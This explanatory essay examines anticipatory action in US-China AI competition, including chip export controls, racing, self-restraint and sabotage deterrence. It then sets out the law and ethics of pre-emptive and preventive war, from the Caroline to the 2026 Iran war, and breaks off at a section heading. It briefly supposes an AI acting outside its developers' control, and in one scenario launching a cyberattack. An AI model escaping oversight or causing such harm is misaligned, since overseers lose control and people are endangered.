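# Pre-emption and the AI Race: Justifications for Restricting Rivals, Racing Ahead and Holding Back

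## What anticipatory action in AI development means

Anticipatory action is any measure that a state or company takes against a threat that has not yet materialised. Governments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) take many such measures and often defend them by pointing to what a rival might do later. Two American positions from the autumn of 2026 illustrate this. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. Qi (2026) relayed the remark from Reuters in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting advanced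 American chips in third countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said that the chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

The chip restriction concerns what Chinese companies might build with the computing power. Johnson's argument assumes that Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped. President Donald Trump gave a slightly different reason that same week, telling reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Proof that China would slow down too would greatly weaken Johnson's argument. It would weaken Trump's less, because his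 argument is about how much the winner stands to gain.

Anticipatory action includes pre-emption, or acting against an attack believed to be imminent, and prevention, or acting against a danger expected later, usually a rival's growing power. International law distinguishes sharply between the two. None of these three men claimed that a Chinese attack was close, so they were defending prevention.

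### The technology and the competitors

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips. A company without its own chips can rent capacity in another firm's data centre, which is what "remote access" generally means, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Compute matters to anyone who wants to hold a rival back because chips are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border, whereas it can do little about already published ideas.

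Frontier developers are the companies that build the most advanced AI models. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* lists the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi among the leading Chinese firms. It also cites a Nikkei count showing that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026.

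Estimates of the American lead over China in AI agree fairly well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from the research group Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It adds two months because Epoch dates each model by its public release, and American developers often keep their best models in-house for months. In June, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

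The gap in compute is much wider. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. IFP estimates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, the evidence that distillation recovers half the lead is thin.

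Whether seven months is a long lead depends on what the leader can do with it, and the terms used to describe this are more speculative. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, adds that most definitions also require a degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" much more loosely. Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر* points out that it is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. When BIS writes of "super intelligence" chips, it means the chips now used in data centres.

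A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described such a lead, without using the term, when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A lead of months could become decisive if AI systems began to build their own successors with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement, because the leader's progress would then speed up its further progress.

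James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. He concludes that a country with enormous economic and conventional military advantages still could not safely invade such a power. If Fearon is right, the strongest version of Bessent's claim fails militarily, though a large lead might still give a country considerable economic and political leverage.

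The last term is dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear technology is dual-use, but it occupies a narrow niche and needs installations that outsiders can observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military applications of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. For example, a model that writes and tests software on its own is a commercial product, and ChinaTalk observes that building a tool to break into a computer is just coding aimed at someone else's system.

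### Five forms of anticipatory action

The forms differ in how far the actor reaches into somebody else's affairs.

**Accelerating one's own work** is anticipatory when a developer speeds up, or a government clears its path, to reach some capability before a rival does. The harm they cite is almost always domination by the rival. Sacks's warning that the United States could lose its lead through overregulation is an example. Fast development is not anticipatory in itself. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". His reported reason was that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Someone who builds quickly because the technology is useful is not acting against a threat, so they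 don't need a theory of pre-emption to justify their speed.

**Restraining oneself.** A developer slows its work or holds back a finished system, or a government makes its own companies do so. The aim is usually to prevent loss of control, meaning an AI system acts outside its developers' control with no reliable way to stop it, and sometimes to prevent misuse by outsiders. According to the Free Press Journal, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said in late 2026 that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said that this had hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

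**Denying inputs.** In preventive denial, a state withholds something a rival needs to build a feared capability, such as chips or the machines that make them. Since 2018 Washington has tightened its controls with the stated intent of limiting both China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The stated harm has been broader in some rules than in others. BIS (2023) referred to exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, while the November 2026 rule refers more generally to foreign actors who would use American computing technology to threaten US security, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) presents the controls as part of a larger effort to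 limit the compute that Chinese companies can put into frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. On that reading, the controls are meant to affect civilian users too. Companies also practise denial. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it, which makes distillation harder.

**Threatening sabotage.** A state warns that it will disable a rival's AI project if the project comes too close to dominance, hoping that the warning will be enough. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a deterrence scheme based on this expectation. The target is the rival state's most advanced project, which may be in a private company's data centre. Defenders of such threats can cite the risk that the rival will dominate other states. They can also cite the risk of losing control of the AI, since a reckless project endangers other states whatever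 its owner intends.

One form of anticipatory action is to attack a rival's project through cyberattack, physical sabotage, assassination or military strike. In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that this belief can have the same effect even if it is false. He also notes that the victim of a covert attack may be unable to tell who carried it out, which weakens the threat of retaliation that might otherwise deter the attack.

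This ranking measures what an actor does to a rival, so it can mislead about overall danger. If the main risk is that someone loses control of a powerful system, accelerating may put more people at risk than denying a competitor chips, even though accelerating interferes with nobody else's property.

### Three kinds of harm

Brundage lists catastrophic accidents, misuse and violent conflict as separate results of an unrestrained race, and the arguments for anticipatory action can be grouped in a similar way. These arguments are often mixed together in political speech, although each needs its own justification.

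Fear of a rival's attack or domination comes closest to a traditional claim of self-defence. Anyone who makes this claim has to show that the rival will have the capability and is likely to use it. Bessent told CNBC in November that American developers must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, Al Bayan reported. Beijing makes a similar argument about American models. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) notes Chinese concern that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model could become a weapon against China's interests. A principle that justifies American action on these grounds would seem to justify Chinese action too, unless its defender can show a relevant difference between them.

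Third-party misuse is the danger that criminals or terrorists, rather than a hostile state, will use a capable model to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons. Fearon regards this wider spread of destructive power as a more serious prospect than war between great powers. The remedy is to control who can use dangerous systems, whichever country they come from. Any developer, American or Chinese, creates the danger by releasing such a model with weak safeguards. Open-weight models make it harder to contain afterwards because users can run them on their own machines. The two governments could cooperate against misuse, as The Straits Times suggests. Evidence that Beijing is hostile to Washington therefore does little to support a measure against it.

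A developer that loses control of its AI endangers itself along with everyone else, even if nobody intends harm. This risk is a direct argument for restraint at home. It could also justify acting against a careless rival, but that would require evidence about the rival's safety practices rather than its military plans. Using loss of control to justify acceleration requires a further premise, that the winner will handle the technology more safely than the loser would have. Trump suggested something like this when he said that winning would help address the risks. Brundage objects that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, so trying to win makes an accident more likely. He thinks this is already visible among commercial developers.

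Some positions that seem inconsistent are easier to follow when the harms are considered separately. Amodei has called for both slower development and tighter controls on chips to China. Slower development is meant to address the fear of losing control, and the chip controls the fear of a rival. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes say that the American advocates of slowing down and their opponents share a single motive, containing China. An outlet run by the Chinese state has its own reasons to print this claim, but Amodei's support for export controls is some evidence for it.

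One of these harms can also cause another. Some security specialists worry that an AI agent acting outside anyone's control could launch a cyberattack that the target government mistakes for a deliberate one.

### Arms races and other kinds of competition

An arms race is a competitive build-up of military power between states that regard each other as possible enemies, in which each side builds largely because the other does. Commercial competition is a contest for customers and revenue. Technological competition is a contest to be first or best at some technology, for the sake of prosperity or prestige as much as security. All three can involve the same laboratories and chips, which makes the phrase "AI race" ambiguous. Kreps and colleagues did not ask their contributors to adopt a single definition of a race, and they cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five separate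 races between the United States and China.

Military AI fits the definition best. Export controls exist partly to keep advanced chips from the People's Liberation Army, and The Straits Times reports that at least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. State programmes to build AI for cyberattack would also fit. The new models released each month fit poorly, since most are products for sale. Humanoid robots, where Chinese firms lead in commercial use, also fit poorly, even though Washington has restricted imports of them on national security grounds.

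It is hard to say whether frontier AI development is an arms race. Companies do it mainly for commercial reasons, but governments increasingly treat the results as strategic assets, and several papers in the RAND collection describe a competition to reach a still undefined weapon that AGI would make possible. The answer depends a good deal on what leaders believe. If each government treats the other's commercial laboratories as weapons programmes and builds in response, the definition starts to apply, whatever the companies intended.

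Some critics think the label is a pretext. The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* describes the China threat as a performance by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular build-out, and cites Gallup's finding that 71% of Americans oppose the construction of AI data centres in their area. This opposition gives executives and officials a motive to exaggerate the threat, but whether the threat is real depends on Chinese capabilities and intentions.

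The label matters because a country that merely loses a market to a better product has not been wronged in a way that entitles it to sabotage the competitor. Anyone defending the more severe forms of anticipatory action against a frontier developer has to show that the developer's work is military in substance, could yield a decisive strategic advantage, or is dangerous enough to threaten people in other countries.

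## Pre-emption and prevention in law and just-war theory

The distinction between pre-emption and prevention comes from *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may resort to force. These rules bind a government that wants to bomb a rival's project, but they apply only by analogy to a government that withholds chips, since an export ban is not armed force. Most lawyers distinguish the two by imminence, the condition that a threatened attack is so close that waiting would remove the chance to defend against it. Governments have tried for more than twenty years to loosen that condition, and in 2026 the United States defended a war against Iran without relying on it.

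### The Caroline and Article 51

In December 1837, the *Caroline*, a small American steamer, was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada who held an island in the Niagara River. A British force crossed the river at night, took the ship from its mooring on the New York side, set fire to it and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died, and the affair brought the two countries to the brink of war, as HeinOnline recounts. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no moment for deliberation. It would also have to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive once they crossed.

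Webster was arguing for the injured party and presumably chose a standard he thought Britain had not met. But Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the standard in 1842 and argued only that the raid had met it. This helps explain why later lawyers could treat the formula as agreed. They took from it the conditions of imminence, necessity (no less harmful measure would avert the threat) and proportionality (the harm done is not excessive for the harm averted). The raid is an odd precedent for striking first, because the rebellion was already under way.

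The United Nations Charter of 1945 made this older right an exception to a general ban on force. Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state may also defend another that is under attack, which lawyers call collective self-defence.

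Lawyers disagree about what "occurs" rules out. Marko Milanovic, as summarised by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions on when a state may use force: against threats it expects in the future, only against imminent attacks, or only once an attack has happened. Mary Ellen O'Connell defends the strictest position in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, rejecting any attack meant to pre-empt something not yet occurring. Nicholas Tsagourias, in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), reads the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American operations against Nicaragua as support for the strict view. But the court expressed no view on imminent attacks because neither side had raised the issue.

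Those who allow some anticipation rely on the word "inherent". They argue that if the right existed before 1945 and already covered the situation Webster described, the Charter preserved it. They also make the practical argument that no sensible rule would require a state to suffer a first attack it could have stopped. Their view now has the wider support. In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025), Terry Gill, a professor emeritus of military law, finds broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. Most of the remaining dispute is about how near the attack must be.

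### Walzer's sufficient threat

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, thought Webster's formula too narrow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he proposed that a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat". His test has three parts:

- The other side shows a manifest intent to injure.
- It is preparing actively enough to make that intent a positive danger.
- Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly magnify the risk.

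Walzer approves of Israel's first strike in June 1967 because he considers the victim's position as well as how soon the attacker might strike. Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers from Sinai, massed troops there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said that the goal in a war would be to destroy Israel. Israel's army consisted mostly of reservists, whom it could not keep mobilised for long, whereas Egypt could leave its regular troops on the border indefinitely. Walzer grants that Nasser may not have planned to attack, but he thinks Israel's fear was justified and that each week of waiting made its position worse.

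Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the 1967 war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. That admission would damage Israel's justification on a strict reading of Webster, but it matters less on Walzer's test, which considers the danger Israel could reasonably see at the time.

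Walzer rejects wars fought to preserve the balance of power. His main example is the War of the Spanish Succession, which England and its allies fought from 1701 largely to keep France and Spain from combining under one royal house. The argument for such wars is that a state loses less by fighting early, while the odds are good, than by fighting later. Walzer replies that power shifts all the time, so a rule permitting war whenever it shifts would produce endless war. He also doesn't count a neighbour's growing strength as a threat unless the neighbour intends to use it. He argues that neither boasts nor the preparations of an ordinary arms race show that intent, unless the preparations break some agreed limit.

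### Attempts to loosen imminence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration argued that the old test assumed an enemy whose armies could be seen gathering. Its National Security Strategy of 2002 held that terrorists and hostile states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. It said the United States should therefore adapt the idea of an imminent threat to its adversaries' capabilities and aims, and act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Critics answered that an attack with no known time or place is not imminent, so the administration was calling prevention pre-emption.

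The invasion of Iraq in 2003 did little to establish the doctrine as law. The US government's formal case relied instead on earlier Security Council resolutions, arguing that Iraq's breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms had revived the Council's authorisation of force from the Gulf War. Gill counts the international reaction to the invasion as evidence against a wider right of self-defence. The weapons that had made the threat seem urgent turned out not to exist, which illustrates the most obvious practical objection to acting on capability and suspicion.

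In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, tried to settle the matter in *A More Secure World*. It accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if no other means would stop it and the response is proportionate. It said that a state that fears a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. The panel reasoned that allowing one state to act alone on such fears would mean allowing every state to do so. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, thought even this conceded too much and insisted that nobody should reinterpret Article 51.

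An objection from the other direction is that the Security Council may be unable to act. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, points out that a permanent member can use force illegally and then veto any response. But the veto does little to explain why a government acted without the Council's authorization if it never asked for it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* notes that the United States and Israel sought no vote before attacking Iran in 2026, and argues that they would have fallen short of the nine votes required even without a veto.

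The Bethlehem Principles of 2012 dissolved imminence into a list of circumstances. Their author, Daniel Bethlehem, had been the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser. Under his eighth principle, which Tsagourias quotes, a government deciding whether an attack is imminent should consider:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- how probable the attack is;
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
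- how much harm it would do;
- whether a later chance to act might cause less collateral damage.

The government need not know where the attack will come, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for its conclusion.

Bethlehem wrote these principles for attacks by non-state groups. Tsagourias applies them to Iran, which is a bigger step than he acknowledges, because a state has territory and a government to lose and is generally easier to deter or bargain with than a terrorist cell. The list also doesn't assign weights to its factors. A government could therefore treat a large enough possible harm as making up for a low probability and a distant date, and "imminent" would then have little to do with time.

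The "last window of opportunity" reading is more demanding. Schmitt developed it in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003) and restates it in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025). On this reading, a state may strike if its adversary has the capability to attack, the adversary has irrevocably committed itself to attacking, and the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive, and it is illegal unless the Security Council authorises it. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, used similar language in 2012 to defend strikes on individuals. Tsagourias reports that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted a contextual view of imminence.

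Gill replies that once a government drops the requirement of a reasonably near attack, self-defence becomes "virtually synonymous with preventive war". He adds that only a handful of states and experts have dropped it. The objection seems too strong against Schmitt's original wording, because requiring an irrevocable commitment to attack, which is very hard to prove, would exclude most preventive wars. It is stronger against how governments have since used the phrase. A window can close because the enemy is about to strike, but also because it is about to repair its air defences or bury a factory.

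### Certainty instead of closeness

In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Ezekiel Vergara, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes replacing imminence with certainty. Pre-emption would mean using force against a highly certain violation of rights, and prevention would mean using it against an uncertain one. He imagines a state, Echoa, that can defend itself against its neighbour Echor only by striking now. In one case, Echoa learns that there is a 5 per cent chance that Echor will attack in three days. In the other, it learns that there is a 95 per cent chance that Echor will attack in ten years. Vergara thinks that a test based on time permits war in the first case and forbids it in the second, and that most people's intuitions are the opposite.

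Vergara explains the usual focus on time with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called a "bias towards the near". People care less about distant events, although only the uncertainty of those events is a reason to discount them. Vergara argues that because near events are usually more certain, lawyers and philosophers mistook closeness for what mattered.

The 5 per cent case is not a serious problem for defenders of imminence. It shows that closeness in time is not enough to justify war, which they already accept. Few of them would call an attack imminent when it will probably not happen, and Walzer and Schmitt both require strong evidence of intent. The ten-year case is a real challenge, but it assumes that a state can be 95 per cent confident of a war ten years away and has no alternative to attacking first. Nobody can forecast a war that far ahead with such confidence, and a state with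 ten years in hand nearly always has something else to try. Vergara admits the forecasting problem but says that it leaves the distinction untouched. That may be right as philosophy, but a government deciding whether to attack needs a test it can apply, and outsiders can at least partly check how close an attack is in time.

Vergara's proposal does not justify preventive war. A state that invades because of a 10 per cent chance of being invaded wrongs people who have violated nobody's rights and puts their lives at grave risk, a risk he compares to drunk driving. In his example, buying a knife is a weak signal of an attack, because most people who buy knives never stab anyone, whereas grabbing for a knife while shouting threats is a strong one. He leaves open how much certainty is enough. He also says little about the size of the harm, so his account does not settle the separate moral question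 of whether a government facing a small chance of annihilation may act preventively.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence. It said that Iraq meant to make nuclear bombs to use against Israel, and that bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was an early last-window argument, but the window was the time left to bomb the reactor more safely. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, so an Iraqi nuclear attack was at least years away.

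The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, recounts that the US representative said there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that another state's capacity to injure or destroy was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. This argument is close to Walzer's distinction between power and threat.

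When Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments complained. Israel kept the operation secret, and Syria had not reported the site. Gill denies that other governments' silence changed the law, because a new rule of customary law forms only when states accept a practice as lawful, and nobody had made a legal claim for them to accept.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile facilities, commanders and nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025. The day before, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack.

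Danon and Sa'ar (2025) told the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* that Iran's weapons programmes posed an "existential and imminent threat". They cited intelligence that Iran had accelerated its weapons work and planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and said that diplomacy had failed. They did not mention Article 51, which the United States invoked after bombing three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (United Nations, 2025) claimed collective self-defence of Israel and said that peaceful measures were exhausted.

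Schmitt thought both sides had a respectable argument. On intent, he thought Israel could reasonably take Iran's leaders at their word when they called for its destruction, and that those who make such threats should bear the risk of being misread. He found capability a harder question. Iran had no bomb, and in March the US Director of National Intelligence had reported that it was not building one, but in April the IAEA's director general had said Iran was "months, not years" from having a weapon. Schmitt was willing to count as capability a weapon that Iran might soon acquire and hide underground. Because talks were scheduled, he was unsure that this was Israel's last chance to act. Tsagourias had fewer doubts and judged the strikes lawful, citing the scale of a nuclear attack and earlier attacks by Iran and its allies.

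Gill saw no sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack on anyone and concluded that the strikes resembled preventive war. Milanovic called them "almost certainly illegal". Their view is the stronger one on the public evidence. Israel's letter described the last window to stop Iran from *acquiring* nuclear weapons, whereas Schmitt's 2003 test concerned the last chance to stop an attack the enemy had already committed to. Israel's defence minister also said that Iran was "more exposed than ever", which is a reason to expect the strikes to succeed rather than evidence that Iran was about to attack.

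Iran cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the UN, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). Western governments responded far more mildly than in 1981. France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, and Britain told the Security Council that the American strikes had alleviated a serious threat. The strikes also cut off inspectors' access. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that the IAEA could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which makes it harder to argue that force was necessary to contain the danger.

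### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, carrying out nearly nine hundred strikes in twelve hours and killing its Supreme Leader. Israel's defence ministry called the attack a "preemptive strike", but the United States made a different legal case. In his *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz described the war as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict and said that any judgement of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct.

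Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, went further in April. In a statement that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), he expressly disclaimed reliance on imminence. He argued that the conflict had never ended, since the parties had only paused in June 2025 and all kept planning for more fighting. In an ongoing conflict, he said, a state need not reassess whether each new action responds to an imminent attack. He kept a version of the last-window argument in a footnote, writing that the last effective chance to defend against a nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained the weapon.

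The ongoing-conflict argument has serious scholarly support. Yoram Dinstein held that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until the enemy is no longer a military threat. Schmitt, writing in 2025, agreed that Israel and Iran had long been in armed conflict, but thought a major new operation after a lull needed a fresh justification.

Finucane objected that President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June war and that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country after it. An armed conflict can also begin with the capture of a single soldier, so the existence of one does not show who had the right to use force. By Rubinstein's reasoning, Finucane observed, Russia could have defended its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by pointing to the conflict it had started in 2014. Finucane also questioned whether the attack was necessary, since Omani mediators had said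 shortly before it that technical talks would continue the following week. These objections look decisive against the American case as Rubinstein put it. If recent fighting and continued planning were enough to justify force, two hostile states could attack each other for years without showing that any attack was imminent.

Iran also claimed self-defence. Khachatryan accepts that claim for its first strikes on Israeli and American forces, but not for its attacks on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi or a hotel in Dubai, because the United Arab Emirates had not attacked Iran. On 11 March the Security Council demanded that Iran stop attacking its neighbours, by thirteen votes to none with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution contained nothing about the strikes that began the war. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that UN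 Secretary-General António Guterres had condemned both sides.

America's allies mostly avoided the legal question. Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part. The prime ministers of Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting "to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon", as quoted in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). That aim is openly preventive and very close to the one the Security Council unanimously refused to accept from Israel in 1981.

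## Can preventive action be justified? The moral arguments

A preventive war can be illegal without being morally wrong in every case, though most philosophers who defend prevention defend only a few rare cases of it. Their argument generally has four premises:

1. An adversary is likely to do grave and unjust harm unless somebody stops it.
2. Acting now would cost less than acting later.
3. No milder measure would avert the harm.
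4. The people whom the action harms are liable to be harmed, meaning that their own conduct has cost them their right against it, or else the harm to them is proportionate.

If all four claims are true, acting now is permissible. Philosophers developed this argument to apply to war, and a measure that kills nobody would need much less justification.

### Evidence of a future attack

Critics object that no government can reliably predict what another will decide to do years from now. In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) adds that the rival's own leaders may not know, and that once a preventive war has begun, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. Signs of an immediate attack can also mislead. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Henry Shue (2005) recalls that Henry Kissinger raised the alert level of American nuclear forces in October 1973 to warn the Soviet Union to stay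 out of a conflict. Moscow could have mistaken the signal for preparation for an attack and struck first.

Randall Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, replies that this is a reason to demand very good evidence, which a government might sometimes have. He imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. The police won't help. A delivery man tells you that the neighbour has received a weapon, such as a mortar, against which you have no defence, but you don't know when he will use it. Dipert thinks you may attack first if your evidence is good enough. The example is persuasive largely because of the earlier attacks and the threats, so it supports acting against a proven aggressor more than against a rival who is merely getting stronger.

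On this view, imminence is only a rule of thumb. People usually learn more as time passes, so a government that can safely wait should do so. Vergara also replaces imminence with certainty, but Dipert says more about how a government should judge its evidence. He wants the government to be "all but certain" and to ask how often the same sources have been right before. If it cannot persuade like-minded governments, especially those with their own intelligence services, he counts that as strong evidence that its case is too weak.

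Iraq in 2003 suggests that allies' agreement may prove little. Dipert thinks the case about biological and nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short of his standard, but that the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to pass his test of persuading others.

Dipert also tried to estimate how many mistakes a policy of prevention could tolerate by simulating a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players gains by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The ordinary players mostly copied their opponent's last move and occasionally attacked at random. The preventive players also sometimes attacked when their opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, and sometimes did so by mistake. They often beat the ordinary players, and with some settings total destruction also fell. When mistakes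 rose well above 10 per cent, total destruction increased. Dipert concludes that the usual presumption against preventive war is misguided, though he says the 10 per cent figure is very sensitive to the payoffs he chose.

The simulations don't support such a broad conclusion. In them, the preventive player knows the opponent's next moves, with some errors added, but the dispute is over whether governments have such knowledge at all. An attack one or two moves away is also more like an imminent attack than a distant one. And a 10 per cent error rate may be worse than it sounds. If one rival in twenty is planning an attack, a government that misjudges 10 per cent of the peaceful ones would strike about two peaceful rivals for every real attacker.

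### The cost of acting now and the cost of waiting

Defenders of prevention argue that a rival who is arming will be harder to fight later. A rising power also cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The defenders' usual example is Hitler, whom Britain and France might have defeated with few losses in the mid-1930s. Luban finds some merit in this, but only because Hitler had glorified violence, practised it and announced his aims. The example doesn't show that governments should attack every rival that rearms.

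Comparing a preventive attack with a later war assumes that the later war is coming. Shue points out that a government that strikes early may start a war that would otherwise never have happened. Dipert's own example supports this worry. In 1953 President Eisenhower rejected an attack on the Soviet Union, which was acquiring the hydrogen bomb, mainly because one attack could not have removed the threat permanently. He also believed that the Soviets could be deterred, and although almost none of his advisers agreed, he turned out to be right.

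Even a successful strike may only postpone the danger. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone criticises prevention as a strategy. He has also questioned the lesson usually drawn from the 1930s, arguing that an early defeat might have left Germany more resentful and still able to recover.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these uncertainties. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival will launch an attack killing 1,000,000 people, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. A strike that would certainly remove the danger would kill 5,000 people, so it appears to save 5,000 lives on average. But if the strike also has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 200,000, that adds 20,000 expected deaths. The expected toll from striking is then 25,000, compared with 10,000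 from waiting.

| Assumptions | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from striking |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% chance of attack; the strike removes the danger | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the strike starts a war | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 3% chance of attack, with the same 10% chance of war | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| 1% chance of attack; the strike halves it and starts no war | 10,000 | 10,000 |

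The two options break even at a 10 per cent risk of war and a 2.5 per cent chance of attack, and again at a 2.5 per cent risk of war and a 1 per cent chance of attack. No intelligence service can tell a 1 per cent chance of an attack from a 3 per cent chance, and there is no series of similar cases from which to estimate either one. A government that wants to strike and an opponent of the strike can therefore find equally plausible figures to support their positions.

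Counting the risk over a longer period can also reverse the result in favour of striking, because a 1 per cent chance each year comes to about 3 per cent over three years. Counting the harm this way is fair if this is the last chance to act. If the government could still strike next year with better information, it shouldn't treat the whole future risk as a consequence of waiting.

### Milder measures

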